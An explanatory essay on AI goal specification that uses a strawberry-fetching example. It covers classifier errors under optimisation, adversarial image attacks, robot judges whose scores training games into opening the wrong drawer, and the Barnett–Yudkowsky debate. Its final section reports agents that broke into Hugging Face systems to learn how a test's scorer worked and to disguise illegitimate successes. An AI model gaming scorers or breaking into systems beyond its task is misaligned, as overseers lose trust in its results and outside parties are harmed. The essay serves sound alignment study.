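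Other sensors can detect other properties. A gripper that measures pressure can tell a soft strawberry from a wax one, though not necessarily from a silicone one. Gas sensors can detect the compounds that give ripe strawberries their smell, but a manufacturer could spray the same compounds onto plastic. Laboratory instruments can detect tiny amounts of poison, but they usually test for a set list of substances. They also usually use up the piece of fruit they test, and they miss any poison that is only in the rest of the fruit.

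The users would probably learn more about the fruit's safety from where it came from than from any of these instruments. A strawberry from a sealed supermarket box is very unlikely to contain botulinum toxin, and people rely on that when they eat one without testing it.

### What an accuracy figure promises

An accuracy figure estimates how often a system will meet a particular standard in cases like those in the test. The harvester with the fan and the best model in the *HarvestFlex* experiment both scored 74%, but the first figure is the share of ripe fruit picked and the second is the share of trials that succeeded. A robot that attempted only the easiest strawberries could score very well on the second measure while leaving most of the crop unpicked.

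With only 50 trials, 37 of them successful, the true success rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 60% to 84%, even if the greenhouse, weather and strawberry variety stayed the same. If those conditions change, the interval no longer applies, and SAM 3's scores for apples by day and at night suggest how much performance can change.

Even a success rate of 74% might be enough for the pedestal task, because the robot can try again. If failures were independent, the robot would succeed within two attempts about 93% of the time, and within three about 98%. Independence is a reasonable assumption when a strawberry slips out of the gripper, provided the robot detects the drop. But if the robot mistakes a plastic strawberry for a real one, it will record a success and not try again, and a second attempt would be prone to the same mistake because the object would look the same.

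## From recognising a strawberry to aiming at one

A classifier that sorts fruit in a shop only has to classify the objects people put in front of it. If its output becomes an AI's goal, the AI chooses the objects, and it chooses them because the classifier accepts them. The AI may then put something on the pedestal that the classifier wrongly accepts, even if such errors were too rare for anyone to notice in the shop.

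### Ten strawberries among a million objects

Suppose an AI can fetch or make any of a million objects, and 10 of them are real strawberries. Its classifier accepts 95% of real strawberries and 1 in 10,000 of everything else. On average it accepts

- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 real strawberries
- 999,990 × 0.0001 ≈ 100 other objects

About 100 of the 110 accepted objects are therefore fakes, and an AI that picks one of them at random has about a 9% chance of picking a strawberry. On a shelf where half the objects are strawberries, 99.99% of the objects the same classifier accepts are real. To give the AI a 50% chance among the million objects, the classifier would have to accept only about 1 in 105,000 of the objects that aren't strawberries, and for a 99% chance, only about 1 in 10 million.

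The calculation assumes that the AI considers all million objects, that they are equally easy to get, and that the two error rates hold for this collection. An AI that starts at the supermarket and stops at the first object the classifier accepts will nearly always come back with a strawberry. But an AI that makes its own objects could find one fake that the classifier accepts and produce a thousand variations on it, and the figure of 1 in 10,000 would then be far too low.

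A second classifier with the same error rates helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Both would then accept about 9 of the real strawberries and, on average, only 0.01 of the other objects. But if both work from the same webcam image, they may well accept many of the same wrong objects.

### When the highest score makes things worse

An AI may also choose the highest-scoring object instead of picking at random from those that pass. Whether this helps depends on how the scores are distributed, which the two error rates don't measure.

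Suppose the scores of the 999,990 other objects follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then 1 in 10,000 of them score above a cut-off of 3.72, and the highest score among them is typically about 4.8. The table shows two possible sets of scores for the real strawberries, each with 95% of them above the cut-off.

| Standard deviation of real strawberries' scores | Their average score | Typical score of the best of ten | What the AI picks |
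|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.36 | 6.9 | A real strawberry, more than 99.9% of the time |
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 4.0 | A fake, almost every time |

In the second case, real strawberries all get similar scores because they resemble one another, while the other objects vary so much that a few score higher than any strawberry. This case seems plausible for an AI that can make almost anything, although real scores needn't follow a bell curve. A wider search makes the problem worse, because with a trillion other objects instead of a million, the best fake would typically score about 7.1 and beat the ten strawberries even in the first case.

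Arbital describes an extreme version, in which an AI learns its goal from examples of smiling faces and turns all the matter within reach into tiny molecular smiley faces. The pedestal task needs only one object, so the AI has no reason to make a vast number. It could still search for the single object that its classifier scores highest.

### Pictures and objects that fool the classifier

Researchers have searched for high-scoring fakes for more than a decade. Adversarial examples, like the pictures Ilyas and colleagues used, are altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to mislead a network. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2014), Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that many of them also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so a second network is often a poor check on the first.

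Ian Goodfellow and colleagues gave a simple method for making adversarial images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015). For each number in the image, they calculated whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then moved it a tiny step in that direction. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each step adds 0.0001 to the score for the wrong category, together they add about 15. In their best-known example, the network identified a panda with 57.7% confidence, then labelled the altered image a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

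An AI that works in a room can't edit its webcam image so finely, but it can change the object. For *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), Anish Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a patterned shell, and an image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different angles. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Tom Brown and colleagues put a printed sticker next to a banana, and a classifier labelled the image a toaster. A person wouldn't have made either mistake. An AI aiming for a high score might likewise leave something on the pedestal that User2 couldn't name.

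### What robustness scores measure

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network also learns from altered pictures with their correct labels. RobustBench, a public ranking, tests the resulting networks with a standard combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 30 robust networks in its ranking for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In that test, an attack may change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255.

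*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores of four leading robust networks on 1,000 of these photographs. The best network classified 79.7% of the unaltered photographs correctly and 62.3% after the standard attack. Another network's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 42.2%.

Such figures apply only to the attacks tested. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, the creators of the standard attack re-tested more than 50 defended networks and found that most of the earlier scores were over 10 points too high. The review also describes a benchmark that tried nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 networks. When each network faced its most damaging attack, accuracy fell below that of random guessing.

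Reznik and colleagues then tested whether robust networks place the boundary between categories where people do. For each pair of networks, they chose two categories, such as lion and garbage truck. They searched the output of an image generator for pictures that one network would confidently classify as a lion and the other as a garbage truck. Each search tried up to 11,000 pictures. Sixty people then sorted the resulting 1,008 pictures, with ten people judging each one.

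The two networks disagreed about every picture, so their rates of agreement with people had to average 50%. One could still have matched people far more often than the other, but each of the four networks agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks did no better than chance.

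The same four networks matched human judgements 65% to 72% of the time on pictures made to divide two other networks. A network was therefore least reliable on pictures selected using its own scores, and an AI that aims for a high score from its classifier selects objects in the same way. Among a further 17 robust networks, those with higher robustness scores were no closer to human judgement.

### What a certificate proves

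Some methods prove that no attack of a certain size can succeed, including attacks nobody has thought of. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter add random noise to many copies of a picture and let the classifier vote. With only two categories, if a share *p* of the noisy copies gets the winning label, no change smaller than

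*r* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the outcome. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, which run from 0 to 1. (In practice the program estimates *p* from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability.)

For example, if σ is 0.5 and 99% of the noisy copies are classified as "strawberry", *r* is about 1.16. Changing all 150,528 numbers in a picture by 0.003 each, which is less than one step on the usual scale, reaches that limit. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of size 1.73, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

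The proof also doesn't show that the original label was right. If the classifier mistakes a plastic strawberry for a real one, a certificate guarantees that it will keep making that mistake after any small change to the picture. A certified classifier can also be too stable. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues made small changes to a picture that led people to categorise it differently, while a certified network provably kept its original answer.

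*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* observes that image classifiers can make mistakes no person would make and still be reliable enough for real-world use. It suggests that an AI with somewhat alien motives might also be reliable enough, but calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to keep a smarter-than-human AI from seeking power. The stakes are lower for a strawberry, and the point about classifiers seems fair as long as nothing is searching for their mistakes.

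### Vision-language models as judges of robots

Robot training now often involves such a search. A vision-language model scores how well a video of the robot's attempt matches the instruction, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This saves researchers from writing a separate test of success for every task.

Many of these judges do well on ordinary test videos. *TOPReward* (2026) tested its judge on 279 robot attempts, 150 of them successful. The judge had a 0.965 probability of rating a random success above a random failure, compared with 0.930 for Robometer, a model trained specifically for this work.

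Individual scores can still be badly wrong. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly placing it there. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, gave the attempt 5 out of 5. The same model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a robot learns from such a judge. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer. Before the extra training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. The table shows how these figures changed, in percentage points, after training on different scores.

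| Source of the score | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another judge | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own record of success | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer could easily tell a success from a failure in which the robot achieved nothing, but it could barely tell a success from opening the wrong drawer. The probability that it rated a random success above a random failure was 0.85 overall, but only 0.54 when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. The overall figure made the judge look accurate, and the success rate alone made training seem to be going well.

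A published training method for Robometer ends an attempt once the judge's estimated probability of success exceeds 60%. In related drawer trials, 89% of the attempts that opened the wrong drawer passed this test, compared with 73% of those that opened the right one.

Luo and colleagues explain the results with a standard formula for training that penalises large departures from the original behaviour. The formula multiplies the frequency of each outcome by *e*^(*r*/β), then rescales the frequencies to sum to 1. Here *r* is the outcome's score, and a smaller β lets training change the behaviour more. Successes had an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and other failures about 0.18. In a simplified calculation using these averages and a β of 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The measured rates after training were 27% for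 successes and 25% for wrong-drawer failures.

An outcome can therefore become more common without scoring higher than success, as long as it scores above the average of the outcomes it can replace. Under much stronger optimisation, the outcome with the very highest scores takes over, as in the bell-curve example. In some of Luo and colleagues' experiments, wrong-drawer failures took over and the success rate fell.

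The effect also carried over to a physical robot. After training with Robometer in simulation, the robot opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, up from 8.3%. In the pedestal task, the equivalent mistake would be taking a tomato from the next bowl. A small red object moving to the right place would look much more like success to the judge than an arm that never leaves the table.

### Making the judge harder to satisfy

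The simplest remedy is to require more confidence before counting an attempt as a success. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a vision-language model asked for a plain yes or no answered yes too often. Accepting an attempt only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false acceptances. But a stricter cut-off helps only to the extent that failures score lower than successes, and Robometer gave the two kinds of drawer-opening nearly the same score.

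Luo and colleagues suggest checking the judge before training. Researchers run the untrained robot a few hundred times, sort the attempts by hand or with a simulator, and see whether acting on the wrong object scores higher than the outcomes it would replace. This check was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction in advance.

They also repaired the score in simulation. After each attempt, the program returns every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, and the judge scores the new pictures. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then looks like one in which nothing happened. With this change, wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points instead of 10.9. In another task, where the robot had to stack a red cube rather than a similar decoy, training on the ordinary score raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%, while training on the repaired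 score eliminated them.

The repair works because the simulator already records which object is which. If a plastic strawberry had got into the bowl unnoticed, the program couldn't identify it as one of the objects to put back.

### Has understanding the word solved the problem?

Robometer failed partly because it didn't identify which drawer the instruction referred to. Leading language models interpret instructions far better, but people have long disagreed about how much of the original problem that removes.

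In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that MIRI's researchers should have become more optimistic after GPT-4. He says they thought it would be hard to write down a function that sorts good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person would, and also hard to get an AI to care about that function. In his view, GPT-4 came close to providing the function, because people can ask it whether an outcome is good and read the answer. They couldn't do this with an AI that understood their wishes but lied or kept silent. Barnett doesn't claim that MIRI's researchers expected an advanced AI to misunderstand people.

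Barnett supports his reading with MIRI's own examples. In one of Yudkowsky's parables, someone wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that harms her. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because its instructions leave out almost everything Mickey cares about. Soares also warned in *The Value Learning Problem* that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". These are all failures to say what one wants. Reviewing his essay a year later, Barnett said more simply that language models usually do what their users mean, and don't follow instructions as disastrously literally as in the old examples.

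Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never expected a highly intelligent AI to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hidden detail in a wish was meant to show how much would have to get into the AI's *preferences*, and that an AI can use the same detail in its predictions without preferring what people want. He compared progress on understanding to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need the bearings but would be impossible to build even with them.

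Others on his side of the argument explained why an AI might recognise strawberries without aiming at them. Training corrects false beliefs about strawberries because they lead to bad predictions, but an AI can predict everything perfectly and still have the wrong aim. Another commenter pointed out that a better world model makes every possible goal simpler to refer to, so it doesn't by itself make the AI more likely to aim at the strawberry than at the judge's approval.

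Barnett's defenders replied that developers choose what training rewards, so they can penalise a bad action just as they penalise a bad prediction. One asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and didn't share them, since nobody understood its inner workings well enough to tell.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the function Barnett describes is useful. Someone objected that a program could just as easily telephone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody would call that progress on alignment. The reply was that a stranger is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model inside the AI would share the AI's knowledge. This is probably the best argument on Barnett's side in the pedestal case. A plastic strawberry may fool User2 from across the room, but an AI that has just moulded one knows that it is plastic. If it sincerely asked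 itself whether this was what the users meant, it would get the right answer.

The 2016 articles about the strawberry partly support each side. They describe identifying the concept as an unsolved problem, which is roughly what Barnett says MIRI believed. But Yudkowsky's toy test starts with an AI that can already learn such concepts, and the hard part is getting it to pursue the strawberry itself.

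Barnett seems to be right that the users' side of the task has become much easier. They can now say that plastic doesn't count, instead of needing thousands of labelled objects to convey it. But his standard for the function is "about as good as humans", and a human judge can mistake a good plastic strawberry for a real one. If a separate language model judges the objects and the AI searches for ones that the model accepts, the arithmetic of the million objects applies to that model too.

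Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, took a position between the two. He wrote that current language models do care about people's preferences, and that the problem is to make powerful AIs care *robustly*. He meant that they shouldn't also care about something else, such as accurate prediction, and that they should still behave well in new situations and under more intense optimisation. On this view, a model that fetches a strawberry when asked is real evidence, but only of how it behaves under fairly gentle conditions.

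### Agents that worked on the scorer

Barnett's side can point to the enormous number of ordinary requests, such as booking a table or fixing a program, where AI systems usually do roughly what people had in mind. Even the greenhouse robots that followed a written instruction to pick ripe strawberries failed mostly at gripping the fruit, and seldom because they misunderstood the request.

Yudkowsky's side can point to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test of cybersecurity skills. According to an early report, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the agents did this to steal solutions to the test. The report added that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had documented dozens of other incidents across all the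 major AI companies.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. An oversight in the test had given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they had already found a way to produce the expected answers. They held back because they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method, so they looked for ways to make an illegitimate success look legitimate. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't running any such check.

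These agents understood what the test was for. They could describe a real success well enough to plan a convincing imitation, and they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the break-in was outside their task. The incident is therefore good evidence for one part of Yudkowsky's reply, that a system can have the intended concept and use it to work out what a scorer will accept, much as an AI might use its knowledge of strawberries to make better plastic ones.

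METR's findings are much weaker evidence about how an AI comes to have one goal and not another, because METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training. The agents might have learned to value high scores in general, or to keep trying whatever the obstacle, and either could produce the same behaviour. METR inferred the motive from what the agents wrote while working. To analyse these very long records, it relied heavily on AI tools that it describes as often unreliable.

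The circumstances also differ from the pedestal task. An agent with an impossible assignment can get a good score only by cheating, whereas the users' AI can satisfy both the users and any reasonable scorer with a strawberry from the supermarket. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board where the attack developed and about 700 took part. Those figures don't show how often agents choose to please the scorer instead of doing the task, because many of the others may never have found the board. To learn which an agent prefers, researchers would have to give it a task that it can do honestly and an easier way to fool the scorer.
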